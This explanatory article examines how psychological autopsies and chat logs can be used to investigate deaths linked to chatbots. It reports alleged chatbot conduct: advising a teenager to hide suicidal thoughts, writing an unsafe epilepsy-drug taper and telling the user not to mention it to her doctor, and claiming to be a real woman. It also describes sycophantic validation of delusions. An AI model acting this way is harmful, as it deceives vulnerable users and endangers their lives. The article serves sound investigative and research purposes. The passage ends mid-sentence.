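# Investigating deaths linked to chatbots: psychological autopsy, chat logs and standards of cause

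## What a psychological autopsy is, and which deaths are in question

A psychological autopsy is a structured reconstruction of a person's mental state, history and circumstances before their death. Investigators build it from interviews with people who knew the person and from records such as medical notes, letters and diaries. The method dates from the late 1950s, when the Los Angeles coroner wanted help telling suicides from accidents. Researchers and courts later adopted it for their own purposes.

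Since about 2023, families, reporters and police have described deaths in which the person had spent part of their last weeks or months talking to a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed messages in conversational prose. The Los Angeles team never had to consider such exchanges. Some of the messages bear on the death, or seem to, and the family wants to know what difference they made. Cara (2026), in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, reports dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI and other companies over suicides, killings and other harms. But there is no agreed way to establish what a chatbot contributed to a death. The term "chatbot-linked death" covers any death in which someone has cited a chatbot exchange as a possible factor, whether or not the exchange was a cause.

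### Cause and manner of death

American death certificates record the *cause* of death separately from the *manner* of death. ASTHO, the association of US state and territorial health officials, defines the cause as an injury or disease that produces death in an unbroken sequence, and without which the death would not have occurred. The manner classifies the death by its circumstances, and certifiers usually choose from five categories: natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined.

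Knowing the cause of a death does not always settle its manner. Scott, Swartz and Warburton (2006), in *The Psychological Autopsy*, repeat a teaching case about an experienced skydiver who died of crush injuries after his parachute did not open. He had high blood pressure, he faced fraud charges, he had been telling people that his life was over, and his business partner stood to lose a great deal of money because of him. The death would be natural if he had a heart attack in mid-air, an accident if the parachute was defective, suicide if he wanted to die, and homicide if the partner tampered with the equipment.

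Who classifies the manner of death depends on the state. North Dakota Health and Human Services allows physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to certify only natural deaths, and leaves accidents, suicides and homicides to a coroner or the state medical examiner. Under the *manner of death* entry in the lexicon of NIST, the US standards agency, the official classifies a death on the circumstances and findings known at the time of certification. This limit matters for chatbot cases because chat records can surface much later. A 29-year-old American woman died by suicide in February 2025, and her parents discovered months of her conversations with ChatGPT five months after her death.

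A death certificate may also omit a chatbot's role. Guidance from Clark County, Ohio, reproduces the National Association of Medical Examiners' definitions of manner of death. A natural death is due solely or almost solely to disease or ageing, an accident involves little or no evidence of intent to harm, and suicide requires an intentional act of self-harm. The certifier works from the event that began the fatal sequence, so a death from pneumonia after a fall is an accident. Because a chatbot's reply is neither an injury nor a disease, a certifier could think it decisive and still correctly record the cause and manner of death without mentioning it.

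Edwin Shneidman, the psychologist who coined the term "psychological autopsy", had little respect for the four categories of death. In *The Psychological Autopsy*, he traces them to 16th-century England, where the coroner's verdict determined whether an estate went to the heirs or to the Crown. In his account, centuries of use had persuaded people that there really were four kinds of death. He wanted death certificates to include an item on what the dead person had intended.

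### Los Angeles

In 1958 Theodore Curphey, the county's chief medical examiner-coroner, had a number of drug deaths whose manner he could not certify, even after toxicologists and investigators had done what they could. He asked for help from Shneidman and Norman Farberow, the co-directors of the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center. A death is *equivocal* when the physical evidence does not settle its manner. Shneidman estimated that between 5 and 20 percent of all deaths that need certifying are equivocal.

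Drug deaths are hard to classify as accident or suicide because the answer depends on what the person expected the drug to do. A laboratory can measure how much of the drug was in the blood, but not that expectation. Shneidman asked whether one woman who had died of an overdose would "be surprised to know that she was dead". To find out, he and his colleagues, including the psychiatrist Robert Litman, talked to people who had known the deceased and reported what they learned back to the coroner.

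*Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy Over 50 Years* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2011) dates the first use of the psychological autopsy in an investigation to 1960. Curphey, the coroner, had no investigators and relied on police reports, which were often poor. The team reviewed several equivocal cases a year, paid for by a federal grant for suicide prevention. After Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, Curphey appointed a panel of experts, whose large staff interviewed her relatives, friends, business associates and psychiatrist under a promise of confidentiality.

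The office later also used psychological autopsies when someone, usually the family, protested against a ruling of suicide, according to *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2013). The coroner remained responsible for the ruling. Mental health experts present their findings at a meeting alongside the investigator, the pathologist and the toxicologist, and the chief medical examiner draws on the consensus when making a decision.

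The method was originally meant to help an official choose between classes on a form, usually two, by providing evidence about one person's intention. Shneidman accepted that it could also explain why someone had wanted to die when nobody doubted the suicide, or why someone with a long illness died when they did. Explaining an undoubted suicide is closest to what many families now ask about chatbots, but the investigator then has no form to complete and no obvious point at which to stop.

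### One death or many

People now use the term "psychological autopsy" for two different activities. In a single-case opinion, an expert forms a view about one dead person for a coroner, an insurer or a court. In research, investigators ask the same questions about many deaths and look for recurring patterns.

Canter (2000), in *Psychological autopsies*, lists the kinds of dispute that lead to opinions on individual deaths: life insurance that is void after a suicide, contested wills, and claims that an injury at work contributed to an employee's suicide. The compensation claims are the most similar to the chatbot suits, because the parties may agree on the manner of death but dispute what an outside party contributed. Canter found no agreed standard procedure for such opinions and very little research on whether they are right.

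The best-known failure, which involved a cruder technique, followed a 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors aboard the battleship USS Iowa. FBI agents relied on material from other people's interviews, conducting none themselves, and concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had caused the explosion as an act of suicide. Technical evidence later supported an accident. Canter also describes a follow-up in which 12 psychologists and two psychiatrists reviewed the material on Hartwig. They agreed only moderately, even though they had far more information than an investigator normally gets.

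Structured criteria help when the question is narrow, such as whether a death was a suicide or an accident. David Jobes and colleagues, whose work Canter summarises, developed criteria that score a death separately for self-infliction and intention. They tested the criteria on 35 known accidents and 28 known suicides, and concluded that a death should count as suicide only if both scores exceeded 3. A comparable instrument for judging a chatbot's contribution would require a set of deaths in which that contribution was already known.

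Researchers were studying groups of suicides before the term "psychological autopsy" existed. The encyclopedia entry *Autopsy, Psychological* credits Gregory Zilboorg with the first such study, an investigation of 93 consecutive suicides by New York police officers between 1934 and 1940. In St. Louis, Eli Robins and George Murphy examined 134 suicides from May 1956 to May 1957, using an interview of a few hundred questions. In *The Question of Suicide*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Murphy recalls presenting the work with Robins at a 1958 meeting, just after two other speakers had said suicide could not be studied because the people who did it were already dead.

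According to Scott and colleagues, the St. Louis study found that about 98 percent of the dead were almost certainly clinically ill, and that 69 percent had told others they intended to kill themselves, often repeatedly and to many people. Interviewers could learn of these statements because they could question the people who had heard them. When someone confides in a chatbot instead, the relatives may have nothing to report.

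### The deaths in question

Chatbot-linked deaths have little in common apart from the chatbot, so it is more useful to sort them by what an investigator would have to establish than to treat them as one group.

Much of the early litigation concerns suicides that followed long confiding in a chatbot or apparent encouragement from one. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, involving seven people, four of whom had died by suicide. The manner of death is usually clear in such cases, but the investigator has to find out whether the exchanges moved the person towards death, made no difference or delayed it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. OpenAI answers that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been having suicidal thoughts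 for years before he used it.

Other people have died while holding a delusional belief that involved a chatbot. In April 2025 police shot dead a 35-year-old American who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he knew through ChatGPT. In such a case an investigator has to establish when the belief began relative to the messages and the illness, and whether the person understood that he would die. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question of understanding in *Mutual Life v. Terry*, a life insurance case that Scott and colleagues recount. It held the insurer liable where a man's reason was too impaired for him to understand the nature and consequences of his act.

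Some of the deaths are accidents. Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76, had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot from Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set off to meet her, although his family tried to dissuade him. He fell while hurrying for a train in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and died after three days on life support. Under the rule about pneumonia after a fall, a certifier would trace this death back to the fall and no further. His intent is not in question, but an investigator would need to know whether he would have made the journey without believing in Billie, and how much of that belief came from the messages rather than from the episodes of confusion he had begun to have earlier that year.

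Explaining a death that followed medical or drug advice requires pharmacology as well as psychology. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that her drugs began to lose their effect around 2021 and that she began having seizures almost daily. She eventually found relief with lamotrigine, although it sometimes interfered with her speech. Amazon laid her off in late 2025. She needed a new job within months to protect her chance of staying in the United States, and she feared the side effects would spoil her interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose.

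Her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. They allege, according to Cara's summary of their complaint, that ChatGPT at times advised her to talk to her doctor but also wrote a 25-day schedule for stopping the drug and told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment. They also allege that it attributed her later symptoms to withdrawal. She died around 12 February, about two days after she stopped taking the drug completely. Doctors called the taper unsafe, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson called her story an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death, as EconoTimes notes in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped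 Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

The official cause is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Under the medical examiners' definitions, that would ordinarily be a natural death, so someone searching death records for harm from chatbots would miss it. Toxicology could help show whether Wan had stopped taking the drug. It is harder to tell whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT, because she had strong reasons of her own. It is harder still to tell whether stopping killed her, because people who take their medication also die this way. Her transcripts, which run to more than 270,000 messages, are highly relevant to her decision but have little bearing on the physiology.

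Drug overdoses look more like Curphey's original cases. Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an overdose in May 2025. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT at first declined his questions about using illicit drugs safely but became more willing to engage over time. His parents' lawyers call the overdose accidental in a press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. Coroners often cannot determine whether an overdose was accidental. In a 2003 federal survey that Scott and colleagues cite, officials classified 75 percent of drug-related deaths in Maryland, and more than 90 percent in Utah, as "could not be determined". In a case like Nelson's, the questions a person typed on the last night might be good evidence of what he expected to happen.

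Finally, some chatbot users have killed other people. The victim's state of mind explains little about these deaths, and the killer may be alive for an ordinary psychiatric examination. After a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife in February 2025, a state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine. When the killer also dies, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did in August 2025 after killing his mother, investigators have to reconstruct the killer's state of mind.

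Shneidman and Farberow designed the psychological autopsy for equivocal overdoses, and it extends fairly naturally to the motives behind a suicide. It is harder to apply to deaths involving delusions, because intention itself becomes unclear. They did not design it for accidents like Wongbandue's, for deaths after medical advice like Wan's, or for killings. Shneidman's "lethality" rating, for example, grades only how far the dead person contributed to the death. It gives a medium grade for disregarding life-saving treatment, but does not rate the part played by anyone who recommended doing so.

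People hold three views about what an inquiry should rest on instead, or in addition. The first gives priority to interviews with the bereaved, who saw the person's life away from the screen. The second starts from the chat logs, the stored messages and replies with their times, because they preserve what passed between the person and the program. The third is that neither is enough, because only a comparison with similar people who did not die can show whether chatbot use raises the risk. The disagreement is over practical questions: how far to trust informants who are grieving and may be suing, who can obtain the logs and whether they are complete, what standard of cause a finding should meet, what incident reports can show when nobody knows how many people were exposed, and who should run the investigation.

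## The case for interviewing the bereaved

A chat log covers only the time someone spends using the program. It does not show whether they slept, went to work or spoke to anyone else that day unless they mention it. Suicide researchers and forensic psychiatrists start with interviews because the people around the deceased saw these things.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent more than 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT about mathematics and became convinced that he had made groundbreaking discoveries. Hyler, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Columbia, recounts the case in *The Trial of ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). Brooks's friends saw him smoking more cannabis, sleeping less and alienating the people who supported him. Brooks is alive, but if he had died, an investigator with only the chat log could have described his mathematical ideas in detail and missed the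 cannabis and the lost sleep, either of which can contribute to delusional thinking.

An investigator also needs to know what the person was like before the chatbot. In an expert report for the French medical research institute INSERM, Batt, Bellivier and colleagues report that about 90 percent of people who died by suicide had a mental disorder, compared with 27 percent of comparison subjects. If an illness began years before the first message, the investigator can attribute less of the death to the chatbot, though the illness may also have made the person easier to harm. Scott and colleagues report that in three quarters of the cases in the St. Louis study of 134 suicides, the talk of suicide was recent and out of character. A sister might recognize at once that such talk was out of character, but a stranger would have little idea from reading a transcript.

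The method also has a long record. The 2003 systematic review *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* covered 76 reports and called the psychological autopsy the most direct technique then available for examining what comes before a suicide.

Relatives cannot report what they never knew. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose ChatGPT conversations came to light months after her death, had confided her suicide plans to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The friend found the log on Rottenberg's laptop, her mother recalls in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. The log contains what Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but only her therapist, parents and friend know what she told them instead. An investigator needs both the log and the interviews to see how much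 she was hiding, and from whom.

### Finding the deaths and reaching the families

In *The psychological autopsy approach to studying suicide*, Hawton, Appleby and colleagues drew on their own and other researchers' experience to review the method's problems, which they judged to be considerable. These included finding cases, approaching relatives, the difficulties interviewers face, and drawing valid conclusions from very different sources. *The Next Generation of Psychological Autopsy Studies* (Conner, Beautrais and Brent, 2012) later made recommendations on interview procedure. According to *Psychological Autopsy* (Sablone, Bellino and colleagues, 2024), no set of guidelines has won general agreement, but research teams tend to follow the same steps.

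Researchers who interview the bereaved begin by finding deaths in official records. In *Psychosocial, psychiatric and work-related risk factors associated with suicide in Ireland*, Arensman, Larkin and colleagues (2019) describe how a researcher visited the coroners' offices in Cork every two to four weeks. The researcher read the file of each inquest that had ended in a verdict of suicide, or in an open verdict that met published criteria for probable suicide. Those criteria already accept an email, a text or a social media post as evidence of intent, so they would also cover a message to a chatbot.

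Chatbot-linked deaths have mostly come to light when a family found a transcript and spoke to a reporter or a lawyer. Investigators who asked about chatbots after every suicide in a district would also find heavy users whose relatives suspected nothing, and people who used a chatbot only for recipes. They would have to look beyond suicides to find cases like that of Bowen Wan, the Seattle engineer with epilepsy.

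Official records do not guarantee access to families. After youth suicides rose sharply in the Netherlands in 2017, coroners identified the deaths and family doctors contacted the parents. According to *A multi-method psychological autopsy study on youth suicides in the Netherlands*, problems with the coroners' registration and the doctors' reluctance to disturb bereaved families hampered recruitment. The researchers conducted interviews about 35 of the 81 deaths.

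Most research teams write to the family first and then telephone. In Cork, the letter went to the next of kin after the inquest, and a researcher called ten days later to discuss bereavement support and then the invitation to take part. The evidence for writing first is mixed. Scott and colleagues cite one team that had fewer refusals when it telephoned first, and another that wrote first and got agreement from 77 percent of those it approached. They advise researchers to write "your son" instead of "the deceased", and never to ask relatives to fill in a long questionnaire about the dead person's personality.

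*Identification of Behavioral, Clinical, and Psychological Antecedents of Acute Stimulant Poisoning* (Antolin Muñiz, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard recruitment can be. The researchers studied deaths from cocaine and methamphetamine in San Francisco and contacted 725 potential informants. Of these, 141 completed an interview, 112 declined, 62 were ineligible and the other 410 were never interviewed. Two people complained that the approach was unexpected, that the letter offered no condolences and that it used the phrase "accidental death", which they took to mean an overdose. The team added condolences, changed the phrase to "premature death" and received only one further complaint about the study's purpose.

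The wording of an invitation would be at least as delicate in a chatbot inquiry. A letter about "deaths caused by AI" would attract families who already believed that and put off those who found the idea absurd. The San Francisco team kept its opening vague, partly to avoid revealing the deceased's drug use to someone who had not known about it. The team explained the focus only once the person was comfortable talking and had been confirmed as eligible. A chatbot investigator could likewise open by asking about a sudden death and the months before it, provided the informant learns of the interest in chatbots before giving consent.

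### When to interview, and whom

Batt and colleagues put the best time for first contact at two to six months after the death, when the most painful part of mourning has passed and memories are still fairly fresh. In practice the interval varies. *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*, a study in Seville, reports interviews typically held between three and 18 months after the death. The timing may matter less for the information than for the relatives. Scott and colleagues cite a finding that relatives were more satisfied with interviews held within ten weeks. They also cite David Brent's finding that, for interviews held between two and six months, timing had no significant link to what informants could tell. They add that investigators should avoid birthdays and the anniversary of the death.

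Chatbot cases give investigators a reason to interview the bereaved twice. If an investigator had interviewed Rottenberg's parents three months after her death, the parents would not have known about the chat log. After its discovery, they could have explained the people and events she mentioned in it. The first interview would still have been useful as a record of what they believed before reading the log.

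Interviewing one informant is seldom enough. *Additional Value of Peer Informants in Psychological Autopsy Studies of Youth Suicides* (Looijmans, van Bergen and colleagues, 2021) compared what parents and peers said about 16 of the Dutch deaths. When first asked an open question about what had played a part in the suicide, the parents and the peer gave different answers in six cases. All but one of the peers added information that the researchers judged meaningful. In six cases the peer knew of school problems that the parents had not mentioned, and in six the peer had noticed different warning signs. One young person had shown self-harm only to peers. In another case the parents suspected bullying, but the peer said there had been none.

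Two of the Dutch cases involved young people who were more active on social media than their parents thought. A friend is probably also a better person to ask than a parent about a teenager's chatbot use. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* recommends asking a parent or partner about early life. The San Francisco interviewers likewise found that relatives knew more about childhood but were less reliable on recent drug use. *Being left-behind, mental disorder, and elderly suicide in rural China* generally used one relative who had lived with the person and one friend, neighbour or more distant relative, each interviewed separately.

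Some people leave hardly anyone to interview. The San Francisco team wanted two informants per death but settled for one in many cases, because so many of the dead had been isolated. In 19 further cases it found no informant. Chatbot investigators should expect similar trouble, and it may well be worst for the people who relied most on a chatbot. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, and 56.8 percent described social isolation. However, these reports were self-selected and nearly all concerned living people.

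### The interview, the records and the timeline

Shneidman described his interviews as partly conversation and partly emotional support, with a good deal of listening. Most researchers now use a *semi-structured* interview, which fixes the topics but leaves the interviewer free to choose the words and follow up on answers. Sablone and colleagues recommend starting each topic with an open question, then asking a narrower one. An interview often takes an hour or two. Interviews using K-PAC, the South Korean national interview tool, usually take two to three hours, according to *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss*.

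The structured part of the Cork interview, for example, includes published scales for suicidal intent, impulsivity, coping and social support, and a list of stressful events such as a bereavement, a break-up or the loss of a job. The interviewer also measures how close the informant was to the deceased and how depressed, anxious or stressed the informant is now, since either could bias the answers. Some teams add a diagnostic interview, in which the informant answers a psychiatrist's standard questions in place of the deceased. *Comparing Childhood Characteristics of Adopted and Non-adopted Individuals Deceased by Suicide* did this and checked the results against hospital files.

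In 2006, Scott and colleagues listed the other records an investigator should seek: psychiatric, medical, school and employment files, police and toxicology reports, notes, journals and computer hard drives. By including hard drives, the forensic psychiatrists' protocol allowed for chat logs long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, though as one record among many. In Cork, the researchers also sent a questionnaire to a health professional who had treated the person, usually the family doctor.

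The investigator can then put everything on one dated timeline. Wan's would show that she lost her job before she asked ChatGPT about the dose, so her reason for changing her treatment came before the exchange her parents complain of. Each entry should include its source, because a date from a pharmacy record is more reliable than a relative's memory of "some time in the autumn".

### Rating the evidence

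Under a good protocol, interviewers record their impressions before colleagues can influence them. In the Dutch study, two interviewers attended each interview and wrote separate reports straight afterwards. The San Francisco interviewers graded the informant's reliability for each section on a five-point scale from highly unreliable to highly reliable. A form from the US Indian Health Service's *Psychological Autopsy Semi-Structured Interview Format* leaves space for doubts about the validity of a respondent's answers.

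Two or more assessors should then rate the case separately and meet to settle their differences. In the study of adopted people, researchers wrote a short summary of each case, and a panel of clinicians and researchers agreed on a diagnosis. The Seville team held a consensus meeting after every interview. Publishing how far the assessors agreed before such a meeting is useful, because the meeting is designed to bring them to agreement.

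Morrin and colleagues published figures on agreement between raters, which suggest that a chatbot's conduct is hard to judge from other people's accounts. A pair of clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, allows for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 1.00 for whether the report described a death by suicide, but only 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs and 0.44 for whether it had encouraged harm. The raters had only short written accounts, and a two-hour interview with follow-up questions might improve agreement.

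For the final report, Sablone and colleagues describe a procedure that David Canter and Laurence Alison proposed in 1999. The investigator sets out the alternative explanations, lists the evidence for and against each, and explains how sound that evidence is and how it leads to the conclusion. Canter and Alison meant the procedure for equivocal deaths, but it would work equally well for comparing rival accounts of a chatbot's part in a death.

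### The Conner checklist

*Introducing the Psychological Autopsy Methodology Checklist* (Conner, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) provides the most developed standard for judging the quality of a psychological autopsy study. Its 16 items cover four domains: reporting, external validity (whether the results apply beyond the people studied), internal validity (whether bias could explain them) and statistical power. Conner and colleagues adapted some items from an existing checklist for health research and wrote others specifically for psychological autopsies.

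Conner and colleagues tested the scale for rating study quality on 26 case-control studies from around the world, which compared people who died by suicide with similar people who did not. Independent raters agreed on 86.5 percent of their judgements, with a kappa of 0.71, which counts as substantial agreement. But coefficient alpha, which measures how closely the items vary together, was only 0.56. Conner and colleagues conclude that a total score may not summarize a study's quality well, so it is better to look at the items one by one.

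An inquiry into a single death can meet only part of this checklist. It can report clearly who the informants were, how the investigator chose them and what they answered. It cannot satisfy the items on statistical power, which is the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real difference. It also fails any item that requires a representative sample of deaths or equal treatment of cases and controls. Sablone and colleagues add that the checklist gives no guidance on qualitative material, which is most of what a single-case inquiry produces. A family's expert who cites the checklist to support an opinion on one death is therefore overstating what it can support.

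### What a chatbot module would have to ask

There appears to be no validated set of questions about chatbots for psychological autopsies. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* (Balt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) used a psychological autopsy to study social media, which is a precedent for adding a module on digital life. The nearest models for chatbot questions are those that clinicians have begun to ask living patients.

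In *Asking About AI*, Khazem and Rodulfo (2026) propose I-CARE (Inquire, Clarify, Assess, Rate and Engage), a framework for clinicians to include chatbot use in a patient's "digital environment history" when assessing suicide risk, alongside substance use and access to means. They say that psychiatry has no established way of doing this, and they describe I-CARE as a starting point for testing, not a validated instrument. Inquiring, clarifying and assessing transfer easily enough to an interview with a relative. Rating the exposure is harder because the investigator must rely on second-hand evidence, and engaging has no equivalent when the patient is dead.

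Khazem and Rodulfo also report that roughly one in five American adolescents and young adults has used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that most of these users had not told a clinician. The absence of a chatbot from a therapist's notes is therefore weak evidence that the patient did not use one. An investigator should find out whether the therapist ever asked.

Other proposals suggest how to ask about chatbots and what to ask. Shaddy Saba of New York University, interviewed in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), wants clinicians to ask about chatbots as they ask about sleep or alcohol, without assuming that the use is good or bad. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America notes that many clinicians fail to ask how much and in what pattern a patient uses AI. Hyler's five questions for patients include whether they have told a chatbot things they have not told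 him or their family. This may be the most revealing of the five, but a relative cannot answer it.

The survey that Morrin and colleagues analysed includes the closest thing to a draft questionnaire for informants. The Human Line Project, the support group that ran it, asked relatives and friends which chatbot the person used, whether the person thought it was conscious, how their behaviour changed and whether they withdrew from others. It also asked them to tick the harms on a list. It did not ask about hours of use, settings, earlier illness or any benefit. Raters found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 54.7 percent of the accounts by users themselves and in 8.9 percent of those by other people. The lower figure probably reflects the missing question about earlier illness more than any difference between the users.

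A fuller module could cover the following ground.

| Subject | Questions for the informant | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Products and accounts | Which chatbots did the person use, and on which devices? Did anyone else use the account? | Shows which records to seek and whether someone else may have typed some of the messages |
| Hours and times | How long did the person use it on an ordinary day, and in the last weeks? Was it at night? | Gives a rough dose and may explain lost sleep |
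| Memory and persona | Did it recall earlier conversations? Had the person given it a name, a character or standing instructions? | Helps explain why it replied as it did |
| The person's view of it | Did they call it a tool, a friend or a living being? Did they repeat its advice? | Bears on how much influence it had |
| Sleep and contact | When did sleep, work or friendships change? Had heavy use already begun? | Puts the changes in order |
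| What it replaced | What did the person do with those hours before? Whom did they used to confide in? | Separates a lost relationship from one that never existed |
| Help | Did it ever calm the person, or persuade them to call someone? | Prevents an inquiry that can find only harm |

Informants are least likely to know about the chatbot's settings. A friend may have heard that Rottenberg's chatbot was called Harry without knowing what instructions she had given it. But relatives can often say roughly when someone changed, and an investigator can compare that date with changes to the product. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too ready to agree with users. In the same month, OpenAI introduced a memory that carried over from one conversation to another. Most of the harms in Morrin and colleagues' reports began in the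 six months from that April, although the growing number of users could explain this equally well.

Investigators can easily misjudge what the chatbot replaced, because a person may have withdrawn from others before using it. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the reports Morrin and colleagues studied, at 20 percent. Some of those people may have neglected their friends for a chatbot, and others may have turned to one because they had no friends. An informant who knew the person a year earlier can help investigators tell which came first.

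Families who blame a chatbot have little reason to mention times when it helped, so the interviewer has to ask. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites a study in which 3 percent of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. The figure is self-reported and cannot show how many would otherwise have made an attempt, but it is reason enough to include a question in the module about whether the chatbot helped.

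Researchers could test much of the module on living volunteers by asking a friend or parent about the volunteer's chatbot use and comparing the answers with the volunteer's account records. This would at least show which questions informants can answer before anyone relies on such interviews after a death.

### Consent and the strain on both sides

Batt and colleagues regard the interview as a psychological intervention as well as a research tool, because it can revive the trauma and affect how someone mourns. They want an ethics committee to approve the procedure and interviewers to have a centre where they can refer anyone who needs treatment. Informants should be able to stop at any time and have their recordings destroyed. A researcher can promise all this, but an investigator collecting evidence for an inquest or a lawsuit may be unable to destroy a recording or keep a name secret, and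 has to say so before the interview begins.

The Dutch team screened potential informants for suicidal thoughts before the interview and telephoned them about a week after it. When the informant was under 16, a parent also gave written consent and a supportive adult was present. The researchers could reach peers only through the dead person's parents. Many parents were reluctant to approach the peers, and they supplied contact details in just 21 of the 35 cases. Going through the parents is an understandable courtesy in research, but if they are suing a chatbot company, it lets one side of the lawsuit decide which friends the investigator meets.

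Many bereaved people nevertheless welcome the conversation. Most of the Dutch parents greatly appreciated the interviews, and in an earlier study in Cork most of the bereaved relatives accepted the support the senior researcher had arranged. But informants often blame someone else in the family, and *Public involvement in suicide prevention* describes how some researchers use different interviewers for different relatives to avoid being drawn into the conflict. It also warns against leaving relatives feeling that they should have prevented the death. A question like "Did you know he was talking to it every night?" could easily have that effect. It would be kinder to ask what the informant remembers of the person's evenings.

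Interviewers need support as well. In Cork they had at least a master's degree, about 30 hours of extra training and a consultation with a clinical psychologist after every interview. In San Francisco a psychiatrist gave them two hours of training in the method, and the grief they encountered sometimes overwhelmed them. The team then limited them to one interview a day and three a week, and introduced fortnightly sessions led by a psychologist. An investigator on a chatbot case may also have to read months of a dead person's messages, so those hours should count towards the limit.

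## The case for starting from the chat logs

A chat log records what the person typed, what the program replied and when each message was sent, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A relative interviewed four months after a death has to rely on memories that may have been influenced by grief, family talk and perhaps legal advice. When the dispute is about what a chatbot contributed to a death, the log is the most direct evidence.

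Much of a chat log's value comes from its timestamps. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, point out that informants recall the days near a death more clearly than earlier changes. Investigators need to know about those earlier changes to tell whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the person's decline. A log dates messages from months before the death as precisely as those from the final days. It also shows when the person was awake, so a month of messages sent at 3 a.m. is better evidence of lost sleep than a father's memory of seeing a light on at night.

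A log also records both sides of the conversation. When a friend may have encouraged a suicide in conversation, investigators often have only the friend's version of what they said. A chat log gives investigators the chatbot's exact words, which they need because they cannot usefully interview the chatbot later. Asking ChatGPT months afterward why it wrote something would produce new text rather than a recollection. A lawsuit cannot change the words in a log, though it can influence which ones people quote.

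People may also tell a chatbot things they would not put anywhere else. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Suicide Prevention in Social Media* (2023), Holly Wilcox describes a study that compared Instagram posts by 89 teenagers who died by suicide with posts by 89 matched living teenagers. None of those who died had posted explicitly about their plans, although some had left hints, such as song lyrics. But Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about plans she kept from her therapist. An investigator who checked only her public posts and medical notes could have missed them.

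### Invisible informants

*Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024) reviewed 22 papers on the weaknesses of the method. It identified familiar problems, such as bias and the lack of a standard procedure, and newer ones involving modern communication channels and "invisible informants". It recommended that researchers embrace these channels and informants. The idea is that a phone or laptop can hold evidence from sources the family would never think to name, such as an online friend or a group chat. A chatbot is an extreme case, because it may have been the person's main confidant without anyone else in the house knowing about the conversations.

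Some families have already given researchers access to such records. Stop Soldier Suicide's *Black Box Project White Paper* (2025) thanks bereaved families for sharing their relatives' devices, which hold traces such as late-night searches for help.

An interviewer can ask an informant, such as a sister, what she meant, but an investigator reading a chat log can't ask the writer. If the log contains the sentence "I'm done", the investigator may have to ask someone who knew how the writer talked whether it referred to life or to an essay. Starting from the log therefore still leads to interviews, but it helps the investigator ask better questions in them.

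### What 19 logs contained

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the first in-depth study of logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran a survey that invited volunteers to upload their conversations, and publicised it through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. The Human Line Project, the support group, supplied more logs after removing identifying details.

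They kept 19 logs after leaving out eight that were not in English, any that showed no evidence of delusions, and others that were hard to process, such as image files. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Journalists had investigated the events behind some of the logs, and their reporting agreed with what the users had typed.

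The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, then *coded* the messages: they attached labels such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", each with a written definition. They began with 53 codes, drawn from the logs and from clinical questionnaires on psychosis, and reduced them to 28.

There were too many messages (391,562) to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required a 9. To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's answers, with three people rating each message. The model's labels matched the majority view 77.9 percent of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was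 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers themselves.

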